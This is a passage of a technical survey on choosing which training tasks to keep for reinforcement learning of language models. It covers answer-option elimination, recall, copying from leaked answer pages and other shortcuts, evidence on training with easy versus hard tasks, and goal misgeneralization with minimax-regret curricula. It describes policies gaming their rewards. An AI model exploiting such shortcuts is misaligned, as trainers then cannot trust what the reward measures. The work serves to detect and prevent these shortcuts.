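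Working out an answer and picking the nearest option accounted for only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. When shown the options but not the question, Qwen3-32B beat chance by 13 points, and every reasoning model did better than every non-reasoning model. Raman and colleagues tested only models that were already trained, but their results show that a policy can exploit the options, and an outcome reward on multiple-choice questions would reinforce this.

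Throwing all such questions away may still be excessive. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, write the chance that a model picks the right option after faulty reasoning as

(1 − λ) × s + λ/n.

Here n is the number of options, λ is the weight of blind guessing, and s is the chance that the model prefers the right option for bad reasons, for example because the others look absurd. Adding options shrinks only the last term. If λ = 0.5 and s = 0.6, going from four options to ten lowers the total from 42.5% to 35%. Keeping four options but making the wrong ones tempting enough to cut s to 0.2 would lower it to 22.5%.

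To test this, Guo and colleagues trained two small models on two-option questions, varying only the wrong option, and then tested them on ten-option questions. They judged how tempting a wrong option was by the model's own mistakes. Qwen2-7B scored 39.9% after training with the least tempting wrong options and 47.0% with the most tempting. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.4% and 53.2%. Randomly chosen wrong options did almost as well as the most tempting ones (46.7% for Qwen and 52.4% for Llama), so it may be enough to avoid the least tempting options.

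However, the test was also multiple-choice, so a policy that had learned to exploit the answer options could have scored well on it. Raman and colleagues found that making the options harder does not reliably stop policies from exploiting them. Removing the options looks safer for a trainer who wants a model to answer open questions.

A trainer can remove the options from a multiple-choice question and still use the question. *FEVO* (2025), which covers training for financial reasoning, describes rewriting multiple-choice questions as open ones and using the different options of one question to make several new ones. Some questions make no sense without their options, such as those beginning "Which of the following". When Raman and colleagues screened out questions that depend on their options, 7,130 of the 12,032 in one large benchmark remained, though the screen probably dropped some usable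 ones too. Rewriting stops the policy from eliminating options, but the policy can still recall an answer.

### Answering from memory

For web research, Chang and colleagues at Amazon discard a question if a model answers it correctly even once in eight tries without tools. Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, use a more lenient cutoff for their model SR²AM. They have a large model answer each web question 32 times from memory, and keep the question if fewer than 30% of the answers (nine or fewer) are right. The next table compares the two rules.

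| Chance of recalling the answer in one try | Chance of removal: any success in 8 | Chance of removal: 10 or more successes in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 34% | under 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 57% | 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 90% | 26% |
| 0.50 | 99.6% | 99% |

Amazon's rule almost always removes a question that the model answers from memory a quarter of the time, while Deng and colleagues' rule usually keeps it. The rules probably differ because the teams had different goals. Deng and colleagues use the score from memory to estimate difficulty because full rollouts with web searches are expensive. By that measure, such a question is still fairly hard, so it belongs in the set. Amazon's team wanted to stop rewarding the policy for remembering, and training on this question would reward a quarter of its attempts to answer from memory.

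The teams also chose different models to test whether a question could be answered from memory. Amazon tested the policy itself. Deng and colleagues trained models with 8 and 30 billion parameters but screened their questions with models of 80 and 235 billion. A larger model usually knows more facts, so this screen should remove most of the questions the policy can answer from memory, along with some that it would have had to research. For the smaller policy, 124,596 of roughly 288,000 web questions remained after screening.

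The team's screen for web questions does not check whether a model with tools can find the answer, so unanswerable questions can stay in. For mathematics, science and tables, where rollouts cost less, the team used an ordinary difficulty filter. For the smaller policy, they kept questions it solved in 1 to 15 of 16 tries, and for the larger policy, questions it solved in 1 to 6 of 8.

However many times trainers test a model, they can miss some answers it remembers, and Amazon's requirement of two tool calls does not rule these out. Chang and colleagues look for such cases by reading rollouts and have not tried to change the reward to prevent them. Late in training, the median successful rollout still contained about 25 tool calls, so the policy was clearly not making only the minimum two. This is some reassurance, although a high count doesn't prove that the answer came from any of the calls.

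Shortcuts that use the tools need a separate check. Questions from public datasets often appear on the web next to their answers, so a policy can search for a question's wording and copy the answer. For Beam, the Reflection Team dropped questions that a model could answer without search and blocked web addresses that matched known dumps of questions and answers. An automatic check also blocked pages that contained both a question and its answer in similar wording.

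### A weak model beside a strong one

The filters described so far require the trainer to guess which shortcut the policy would take. In theory, comparing a weak model with a strong one avoids this. If the weak model does as well on a task as the strong one, the task probably doesn't require whatever the strong model is better at.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, used the comparison to build a training set covering six fields, including mathematics, code and logic puzzles. They ran a weak model with 7 billion parameters and a strong one with 30 billion, 16 times each on every task. They discarded a task if any of these held:

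- the weak model solved it at least 15 times;
- the strong model never solved it;
- the weak model solved it more often than the strong one, which the team put down mainly to wrong reference answers.

Two fields had stricter rules. In mathematics, the team also dropped a task if the strong model solved it at least 12 times and led the weak model by six successes or fewer. In science, where a small and less dependable language model did the grading, they dropped every task with a lead of less than eight. A task that the weak model solves twice and the strong model solves eight times would stay in mathematics, because the strong model still fails half the time, but would be dropped in science, because the lead is only six.

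These rules removed 54% of the mathematics tasks that had survived earlier cleaning and 88.6% of the science tasks, leaving about 3,600 in science. The whole set shrank from 209,600 tasks to 91,900.

Sixteen runs per model are too few for a reliable comparison when the models' success rates are close. If both models solve a task half the time, the weak one will succeed in more runs by chance in 43% of cases, and the filter will remove the task. This probably does little harm, since equal success rates are no evidence that the task needs the stronger model's skill.

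The Reflection Team adopted the idea for Beam. In mathematics and science, they removed questions on which the strong model did worse than the weak one. In web research, they kept a question if the strong model's success rate was at least 12.5 percentage points higher than the weak model's, or if the weak model never solved it. The second condition keeps questions that neither model solves, which is odd because the team wanted every question to provide a reward signal. Their other filters, for wrong answers and unreachable websites, presumably remove many of these.

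They also dropped mathematics and science questions that Beam's initial checkpoint often solved with a low thinking budget. They said this was to avoid wasting compute, but the rule also works as a baseline filter, with a baseline between a blind guess and a full attempt. It would catch shortcuts that take a few lines of reasoning, which Kimi's test would miss. It would also catch easy questions that the model solves legitimately, with no way to distinguish them from questions solved by a shortcut.

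A gap between two models also doesn't show why the strong one did better. The strong model may reason better, but it may also remember more facts or be better at exploiting answer options, as the reasoning models were in Raman and colleagues' experiments. If the strong model solves a multiple-choice question by elimination and the weak one doesn't, the gap is wide and the filter keeps a question that Beam's form rules would remove. Comparing models therefore works best for detecting crude shortcuts that any model can take.

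### Which shortcuts each filter detects

Developers often combine these filters, and Beam's training used some version of nearly all of them. Even so, the Reflection Team kept removing tasks when training runs revealed new exploits. The table below lists the shortcuts each filter can and cannot detect.

| Filter | What it removes | Shortcuts it can detect | Shortcuts it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
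| Guessing without reasoning (*Kimi k1.5*) | Questions guessed in any of 8 tries | Blind guessing and instant recall | Search or enumeration in the written reasoning; many guesses that rarely succeed |
| Screening for rare guesses (Yue and colleagues) | Problems answered directly now and then, but not often | Lucky hits over hundreds of tries | Reliable recall, since it keeps problems with high direct success |
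| Doing nothing (Reflection Team) | Tasks that give a reward for no action | Verifiers that pass by default | Any exploit that takes an action |
| Rules about form (Reflection Team, *Teaching LLM to Reason*) | Questions with answer options or few possible answers | Elimination and guessing from a short list | Recall or pattern-spotting on open questions |
| Answering without tools (Chang and colleagues, Deng and colleagues) | Questions answered from memory once in 8 tries, or at least 10 times in 32 | Recall | Copying from leaked answer pages; facts that the policy knows and a separate screening model does not |
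| Low thinking budget (Reflection Team) | Questions the initial checkpoint often solves with little reasoning | Brief shortcuts, mixed in with real competence | Shortcuts that take long reasoning |
| Weak model beside strong (Cheng and colleagues, Reflection Team) | Tasks where the strong model has too small a lead, or none | Shortcuts that both models take equally well | Shortcuts that only the strong model can use |

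## Does training on the harder remainder make a better model?

Every filter in the table above removes easy tasks more often than hard ones, so the remaining tasks are harder on average than the original set. Several teams have trained models on the easier and harder parts of the same dataset, and their results conflict. Most of the teams sorted tasks by difficulty alone and did not check how the model solved the easy ones.

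### Training on the hardest tenth

The best evidence for training on hard tasks comes from *Hard Examples Are All You Need*. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) asked which tenth of a dataset a trainer should pick if there is no money for more. They had each model attempt every problem several times and ranked the problems by success rate. They then used GRPO to train separate copies for 1,000 steps each on the easiest tenth, a tenth from around the median, the hardest tenth and a random tenth.

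One dataset was GSM8K, with 7,473 grade-school word problems. The other had only 125 training problems, all about tracking seven objects through a series of swaps, so each tenth contained about a dozen. The table gives the change in test accuracy in percentage points.

| Dataset and model | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Hardest tenth | Random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
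| GSM8K, Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| GSM8K, Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |
| Swaps, Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | 13.6 | −1.6 |
| Swaps, Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
| Swaps, Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 | 28.8 |

Pikus and colleagues summarise their results as gains of up to 47% from hard problems and 3 to 15% from easy ones, but no gain in their tables exceeds 40.3 points, and the range for easy problems fits only four of the seven rows. The hardest tenth of problems did best in all seven comparisons. However, its lead over a random tenth is a fairer measure of what choosing by difficulty adds, and on GSM8K that lead was only 1 to 5 points. The clearest lesson is to avoid training a strong model on its easiest problems alone.

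The team's explanation is that hard problems keep giving mixed results. They define the "learnable percentage" as the share of training steps in which the rollouts earned different rewards, because rollouts that all earn the same reward all have zero advantage. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the learnable percentage was 3.7% with the easiest problems and 34.1% with the hardest. Across all runs, it accounts for about two thirds of the variation in gains. Llama-3.1-8B started much weaker at GSM8K, so even its easiest problems gave mixed results in 21% of steps, and training on them helped almost as much as training on the hardest.

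The number of mixed groups doesn't fully explain the gains, though. On GSM8K, the random tenth always gave slightly fewer mixed groups than the middle tenth, yet it produced the larger gain in three of the four models, perhaps because a range of difficulties is useful in itself.

In a second experiment, the team trained only on problems that the starting model solved less than a quarter of the time. Accuracy averaged 86% over six runs, compared with 82% for training on all the problems. For Qwen3-4B, 41% of a sample of 1,000 GSM8K problems fell into this group. That share is high for a 2025 model on grade-school arithmetic, so some of the failures may have been badly formatted or unfinished answers, which a model can quickly learn to avoid.

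Pikus and colleagues also report that only the model trained on hard problems improved on a much harder competition, from 33.3% to 40% with eight attempts per question. The test had 15 questions, so the improvement is one question.

### Accuracy and coverage

Most of the figures so far measure how often a model is right on a single attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, averaged over the problems in a test. For one problem with pass rate p, it equals

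1 − (1 − p)^k.

With a large k, pass@k measures coverage, meaning the share of problems the model can solve at all. Accuracy and coverage can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 5%. Its average accuracy is 32.5%, and in 256 attempts at each it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the first pass rate to 100% and lowers the second to zero, accuracy rises to 50% while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

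In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) observed this pattern when they trained models with GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose steadily, but pass@256 fell below the untrained model's after about 300 of the 500 steps.

Their explanation is that all problems share the same parameters, so an update on one problem disturbs the others. If a training step uses rollout A, the log-probability of a solution B to some other problem changes by roughly

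learning rate × advantage of A × overlap between A and B.

The overlap is the dot product of two directions in parameter space, one that makes A more likely and one that makes B more likely. Suppose B is a correct solution and A is a failed attempt written in the same style. A's advantage is negative and the overlap is positive, so training on A makes B less likely. Nguyen and colleagues collected correct solutions from the starting model and found that the probability of these solutions kept falling during training.

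Solutions to problems that the policy often solves can survive this disturbance because new successes keep reinforcing them. Problems it rarely solves get little reinforcement, and once their correct solutions stop appearing among the rollouts, the reward cannot restore them. A policy can also lose a whole method of solving problems. The Qwen2.5-Math models sometimes write a program and sometimes reason in words. Reasoning in words worked better on the training problems, and under GRPO the models almost entirely stopped writing programs. Coverage then fell on Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative problems on which programs had been more accurate.

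The team's remedy, called SELF, filters problems during training. The policy first answers each problem greedily, always choosing the most probable next token, and trains on the problem only if that answer is wrong. On Minerva, the 7-billion-parameter model started with an accuracy of 11.6% and a pass@256 of 66.9%. GRPO changed these to 29.4% and 60.7%, and SELF to 30.4% and 71.7%. Over three models and four benchmarks, SELF had better coverage than GRPO in all 12 comparisons and than the untrained model in nine. Its single-attempt accuracy was higher than GRPO's in only five.

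So the case for SELF rests more on preserving rare solutions than on accuracy. SELF also penalises the policy for becoming less likely to produce the starting model's outputs, which might account for much of the preserved coverage. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the filter without this penalty, so even that case is incomplete.

In a blog post, Ye, who co-wrote the hard-examples study, recommends a similar filter that takes less compute. It runs the starting model once on each problem and keeps the problems the model fails. A single attempt selects only loosely for difficulty. It keeps half of the problems with a pass rate of 0.5 and a tenth of those with a pass rate of 0.9, along with every problem the model can never solve.

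### Hard problems that set the model back

Small models may do better without hard problems. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems with human-assigned difficulty levels from 1 to 5. They trained one copy of each model on all five levels and another only on levels 1 to 3. Leaving out the hard levels raised accuracy from 18.7% to 21.5% for the smallest model and from 36.6% to 38.4% for the middle one. It made almost no difference to the largest model's accuracy (47.0% and 46.9%) and cut the number of training steps by more than half.

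The 1.5-billion-parameter model did better on hard problems when it had not trained on them. It scored 29.0% at level 4 and 14.9% at level 5, compared with 24.9% and 12.5% when it trained on the full set. The smaller training set doesn't explain this, because training on a random sample of the same size, drawn from all levels, gave even worse results than the full set.

Yadav and colleagues think that such small models solve hard problems too rarely to get a steady signal, and that the occasional successes add noise. This is consistent with GRPO, which gives a single success among eight rollouts an advantage of +2.65. Length limits may also contribute. The two larger models wrote longer solutions to level 5 problems and often reached the limit before answering, so training may have discouraged long reasoning as well as wrong reasoning.

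*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sorts the MATH training problems by how often the starting model solved them in eight attempts, instead of by human labels. The team trained separate copies of that model on each group with GRPO and averaged each copy's accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Always solved | Solved at least sometimes | Never solved | All problems |
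|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 30.9% | 33.6% | 38.1% | 31.9% | 37.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.1% | 43.0% | 47.6% | 35.4% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 21.3% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 19.7% | 20.8% |

For the two Qwen models, the never-solved problems were clearly the worst choice. The middle group's lead over the full set is much less certain. For the smallest model it is 0.5 points, less than one more correct answer on AIME would add. The paper also defines the middle group in two ways, with and without the problems the model always solved, so that group may have contained many easy problems.

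The team then trained the smallest model on one problem at a time, using ten problems from each group. Accuracy on a 500-problem test started at 64.0% and ended between 65.0% and 68.6% after training on an easy problem, between 64.6% and 72.0% after a medium one, and between 48.0% and 71.4% after a hard one. The model never earned any reward on three of the ten hard problems, and training on them changed its accuracy little. In one run that lowered accuracy, the model learned to write an answer without any working. On the most helpful hard problem, the model's reward was already 0.43 at the start of the run, so its eight earlier failures on that problem were probably bad luck.

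Some problems look hard only because the answer key is wrong. One of the study's harmful examples asks for the total cost of pills taken over 14 days, but the key gives the cost for one day. Any filter that keeps the problems a model fails will also keep these errors. If 2% of a dataset's keys are wrong and a filter keeps only the hardest tenth of the problems, up to 20% of the keys it keeps could be wrong.

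The team looked for changes inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. In the runs on single problems, training on easy problems strengthened features that respond to finishing a sum or announcing a result. Medium problems strengthened features for solution steps such as "substituting" and "simplifying". Hard problems weakened those features and strengthened others that respond to words such as "therefore", "so" and "is", which the team interprets as verbose filler.

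This interpretation is open to doubt. The team illustrates it with only a handful of features, and "therefore" is as common in good proofs as in padding. Their analysis of the larger training runs also partly contradicts it. They found 35 features that grew stronger only with the never-solved problems, compared with five for easy problems and four for medium ones. Some of the 35 promote words used in deduction, such as "implies", "assume" and "conclude". The drop in accuracy is better evidence against training on the hardest problems than the features are.

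### Easy tasks that lead to hard ones

When a policy never solves a task, easier versions of it can get training started. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, demonstrated this with a search puzzle. The model receives a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, which has several branches running outward from a centre. It must give the path from the centre to a named endpoint. It can do this by following one branch to its end and, if that branch is wrong, going back to try the next.

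The target task had ten branches of ten nodes each, and the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved it. A version of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation learned nothing, as expected when every reward is zero. Three methods designed for sparse rewards failed too:

- VinePPO scores each reasoning step by how much it changes the success rate of further rollouts from that point. No rollout ever succeeded, so every score was zero.
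- Progress rewards also score the steps, but with rollouts from a separate helper model. Helpers that solved 65% or 85% of the target tasks gave nonzero scores at least half the time, yet the policy's answers often degenerated into repeated words or characters.
- Best-of-N training aims for at least one success among several attempts, which should encourage variety. Depending on the settings, it produced repetitive text or stayed at zero.

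The same simple version of GRPO learned to solve the ten-by-ten graphs when the training data was changed so that half of the tasks had five branches of five nodes.

Two other kinds of easy graph did not help. With two branches of five nodes, the policy learned to check two branches and then answer. With five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the endpoint in the list and never needed to backtrack. In both cases it mastered the easy half of the training tasks and made no progress on the other half. (Checking two branches out of ten ought to succeed one time in five, so the policy presumably also lost its way on the longer branches.)

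The five-by-five graphs helped because they exercise the same skill as the target task. Both require the policy to follow a branch without inventing connections, go back when the branch is wrong, and work through the remaining ones. A model trained only on five-by-five graphs solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten graphs. Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that routines learned on easy tasks shrink the search, because the policy then tries combinations of a few routines instead of strings of individual tokens.

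A trainer can't always tell in advance which easy tasks will have this effect. But when Prakash and Buvanesh mixed all four kinds of graph in equal parts, the policy learned to solve every kind, including the ten-by-ten graphs. They tested one small model on one puzzle, so it's unclear whether mixing every kind of task works as well in mathematics or programming.

There is weak evidence that training on easier problems helps in mathematics. Yadav and colleagues tested their models on MATH problems with numerical answers. Training on the easier GSM8K beat training on all levels of MATH, 44.6% to 39.0% at 1.5 billion parameters and 54.1% to 51.2% at 3 billion, but did worse at 0.5 billion, 16.3% to 20.2%. GSM8K answers are all numbers, however, so part of the gain may come from practice at giving a number.

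### Can the results be reconciled?

Some of the conflict comes from the word "hard", which can mean harder than the other tasks in a dataset or so hard that the policy being trained almost never succeeds. The hardest tenth of an easy dataset may still provide regular successes to learn from. Tasks that the policy almost never solves provide no signal, or only a few successes that may be lucky. This difference explains why models learned so little from the never-solved MATH problems and nothing from the ten-by-ten graphs alone.

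It also implies that a hard problem becomes useful once the policy can sometimes solve it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, using olympiad problems that a 4-billion-parameter model solved less than a quarter of the time. They showed the model part of a human solution as a hint and had it write its own solution from the beginning. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions and its unaided successes, then ran ordinary reinforcement learning. The model learned faster and reached higher final scores on three benchmarks than it did with reinforcement learning alone. Fine-tuning directly on the human solutions was much less effective.

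The interpretability study found something similar when the team rewrote the never-solved MATH problems to give the answer and ask for one of the original numbers. For the smallest model, this raised the average from 31.9% to 36.9%, close to the result for the full set, although the rewriting also produced more training questions.

A starting pass rate does not always show which kind of hard problem a trainer has. Pikus and colleagues sampled five attempts at each GSM8K problem, so a success rate below a quarter means one success or none. For Qwen3-4B, 41% of the sampled problems were in that range, so the hardest tenth probably consisted mostly of problems with no successes. Their starting pass rates look much like those of the never-solved MATH problems, but during training about a third of their groups of attempts contained both successes and failures, and accuracy rose sharply.

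The difference may lie in how pass rates change during training. The factor p(1 − p) is the same at 5% as at 95%, so it doesn't favour hard tasks over easy ones. But as the model improves, a hard task's pass rate rises through the middle range, where the signal is strongest, while an easy task's rises towards 100%, where the signal vanishes. If Qwen3-4B failed many grade-school problems because of poor formatting, its pass rates on them could rise quickly. A small model's pass rate on a competition problem may stay near zero if it lacks the mathematics to solve it.

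"Easy" is just as ambiguous, because an easy task can let the policy either practise the intended skill or bypass it. The graph experiment had both kinds, and only the tasks that required the skill prepared the policy for the target task. The helpful graphs were only relatively easy. The starting model solved three-by-three graphs just 20% of the time, so it probably solved the five-by-five ones less often.

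A baseline filter with a strict threshold could have discarded the graphs that teach the policy to search. Suppose the baseline picks two branches at random and follows them correctly. It solves a two-branch graph every time and a five-branch graph 40% of the time. If the filter discards any task that the baseline solves at least once in eight tries, it has a 98% chance of removing a five-branch graph and an 83% chance of removing a ten-branch graph. A threshold of one half would remove the two-branch graphs and keep most of the others.

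These distinctions don't explain the results of Yadav and colleagues. Their middle model solved about a quarter of level 4 problems, so that level probably contained many problems in a useful range, yet adding levels 4 and 5 to the training set lowered its accuracy on both. The distinctions also don't explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained almost seven points from problems it had already solved in all eight attempts, even though such problems should rarely give mixed results.

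The loss of coverage also varies between experiments for reasons other than the choice of tasks. Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved pass@k over a wide range of k, while Nguyen and colleagues found a decline at large k. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to their starting model and to their use of 64 rollouts per problem instead of 8. More rollouts give a rare correct solution more chances to appear and earn a reward.

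## Does discarding the easy tasks remove the shortcut?

A policy can score better after training on a filtered set and still take the shortcut wherever it works, so the accuracy figures above don't show whether filtering changes how the policy solves tasks. The clearest evidence comes from small maze games, where researchers can move the goal and watch where the agent goes. These experiments suggest that discarding easy tasks can remove a shortcut, but only if the original set contains some tasks where the shortcut fails.

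### The mouse that runs to the corner

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a policy stays capable in new situations but pursues a proxy for the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations. In one, a neural network steered a mouse through mazes and earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, so going to the corner earned as much reward as going to the cheese. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still found its way competently to the corner and ignored the cheese.

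The reward was correct, because the mouse was rewarded only for reaching the cheese. A faulty reward would give unwanted behaviour a high score, but this mouse scores badly as soon as the cheese is moved. Going to the corner is a shortcut in the sense used so far, although researchers on goal misgeneralization usually describe it as a wrong goal rather than a wrong method. A filter doesn't need to distinguish the two, because the reward depends only on what the policy does.

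A little variety in training sometimes fixes the problem. In the platform game CoinRun, where the coin is normally at the right-hand end, the agent learned to run right and often skipped a coin placed elsewhere. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The maze required more variety. The mouse kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region around the corner.

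### Levels that tell the two goals apart

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turned these observations into a theory. They call one configuration of a game a level, which corresponds to a task, and the total reward a policy earns there its return. (Later rewards count slightly less, so shorter routes are better.) They classify levels by comparing a true goal with a proxy goal:

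- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal.
- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return on the true goal.

If the cheese is in the corner, the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese, so the level is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is elsewhere but reachable, a mouse that runs to the corner and stays there gets no reward, so the level is distinguishing. If walls seal off the cheese, no policy gets a reward, so the level is non-distinguishing even though the cheese isn't in the corner. Likewise, training a language model on an impossible question doesn't favor research over recall, even if recall always fails, because research fails too.

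The dangerous case is when distinguishing levels make up a very small share α of the training set but a large share β of the levels in deployment.

### Average reward and worst-case regret

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average return over the training levels. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and training stops at a policy whose average is within ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show in their first theorem that if α is no larger than ε, at least one such policy pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best return on the true goal.

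To prove it, take a policy that pursues the proxy on every level and neglects the true goal on distinguishing levels. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average training loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance ε. In deployment it loses more than C on a share β of the levels. For example, suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes and training stops within 0.02 of the best average. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, which is within that tolerance. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of deployment mazes and the mouse loses more than 0.8 on each of them, its average deployment loss exceeds 0.72.

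The theorem shows only that ordinary training permits the proxy. Whether a policy learns it depends on which goal is easier to learn. A share α of distinguishing levels above ε doesn't guarantee safety either, because a policy can still follow the proxy on some of those levels. If following the proxy loses the whole reward each time, the policy can follow it on at most a fraction ε/α of them.

The alternative objective uses regret, which is the best achievable return on a level minus the policy's return. Minimax training minimizes the policy's regret on the worst possible mixture of levels. According to the second theorem, any policy within ε of that minimum is also within ε of the best return in deployment, for every α.

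The policy can see the layout of each level, so some policy plays every level optimally and has no regret on any of them. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels, including the one in deployment. A mouse that always runs to the corner cannot meet this standard, because one possible mixture consists entirely of mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Conversely, a policy that comes within ε of the best return on every mixture is within ε of the minimax solution.

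Training on the levels with the lowest return does not work. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this on the cheese maze, for most training mixtures about 80% of the selected levels were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels with the cheese in the corner. The resulting policies did badly even when the cheese was in the corner. Selecting levels by regret avoids this problem because the best possible return on an unsolvable level is zero.

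But choosing tasks by regret can also fail when the policy can't see everything it needs. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the policy but have the goal on opposite sides. A correct turn gives a reward of 1 and a wrong turn gives -1, so the policy can only guess and averages 0, a regret of 1 that no training can reduce. If the other mazes have a regret of at most 0.9, a method that always picks the highest regret keeps choosing the T-mazes over mazes where the policy could still improve. The question about a coin just flipped would cause the same problem if the solver used for comparison had seen the coin.

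### Finding levels with high regret

Trainers seldom know the best achievable return, so they have to estimate it. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) does this with a method called PAIRED, which trains three networks. Two of them, a protagonist and an antagonist, attempt the same levels, and the protagonist is the policy that the trainer cares about. The third network builds the levels, and its reward is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. It gets no reward for an unsolvable level, where both score zero, or for one that both master. Its reward is highest when the antagonist solves a level and the protagonist does not. On two difficult mazes designed by people, PAIRED's protagonist succeeded in 40% and 18% of trials, while a policy trained on random levels never succeeded.

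Prioritized level replay is the regret-based method most similar to a task filter. It selects levels instead of building them. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) proposed a version that draws random levels, estimates the policy's regret on each, and stores the ones with the highest estimates. The policy trains only on stored levels, and its attempts at new ones are used only to estimate regret. Jiang and colleagues proved that if this process reaches an equilibrium, the policy minimizes its worst-case regret. The guarantee is weaker if the policy also trains on the unselected levels.

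*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced ACCEL, which makes small random edits to stored levels, such as adding or removing a wall, and keeps an edited level if its estimated regret is high. This works to the extent that similar levels have similar regret.

### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training to prioritized level replay and ACCEL in three games on a 13-by-13 grid. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and reaching the dish without the cheese ends the attempt with no reward. In the third, the mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. Training levels usually have three keys and ten chests, so it makes sense to collect every key. The levels that distinguish collecting keys from opening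 chests have ten keys and three chests, so collecting every key wastes time.

The team varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested each policy on distinguishing levels. Ordinary training drew levels from a fixed mixture. The regret-based methods started from the same mixture but chose which levels to train on. To choose, they used either the exact best return, which a program calculated for each level, or an estimate based on the highest return the policy had achieved on that level so far.

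| Game | Proxy goal | Share at which ordinary training succeeded | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% | Every version succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% | Succeeded at some shares where ordinary training failed |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | About 10% | ACCEL was robust with exact regret, but did worse than ordinary training with estimated regret |

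ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, down to 0.001%. Prioritized level replay with estimated regret was the weakest of the regret-based versions overall. Where these methods worked, they chose distinguishing levels far more often than those levels appeared in the original mixture. This supports the explanation in the theorems, although no method reached the theoretical ideal.

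The threshold also depends on how conspicuous the proxy is. In the dish game, the team repeated the dish's position in six channels of the policy's input but gave the cheese only one. When the dish also had one channel, even ordinary training was fairly robust at low shares. So the 1% and 10% figures are specific to these games.

Training for longer helped much less than selecting better levels. In the dish game, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, ordinary training improved slowly after its first 200 million steps. At lower shares, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match the results of most regret-based methods after 200 million. The regret-based runs took about twice as long per training step because of their extra attempts, but this was far smaller than the roughly sevenfold difference in steps.

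The failure in the keys-and-chests game came from inaccurate estimates of regret. Distinguishing levels had only three chests, so the policy rarely earned a high return there by chance. The highest return so far therefore stayed well below what was possible, which made the estimated regret too low. As a result, both regret-based methods picked distinguishing levels no more often than chance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that ACCEL's flexibility worsened the problem, since it could fill its store with edited copies of misleading levels. Researchers are still working on the problem, as in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

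### What a baseline filter does to the share

None of these experiments tested a baseline filter or a language model, so applying their results to filtered tasks is an inference. It rests on the share of distinguishing tasks, which a baseline filter should raise by discarding tasks that the shortcut solves, much as the regret-based methods raised it.

Take a pool of 100,000 tasks, of which 1,000 (1%) are distinguishing. Suppose that the filter keeps all of these and removes 95% of the other 99,000. The retained set has 1,000 distinguishing tasks and 4,950 others, so the share rises to about 17%. In general, if α is the share before filtering, r the fraction of other tasks that the filter removes, and k the fraction of distinguishing tasks that it keeps, then

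share after filtering = kα / (kα + (1 − r)(1 − α)).

The next table assumes that the filter keeps every distinguishing task.

| Share before filtering | Filter removes 80% of the others | Removes 95% | Removes 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
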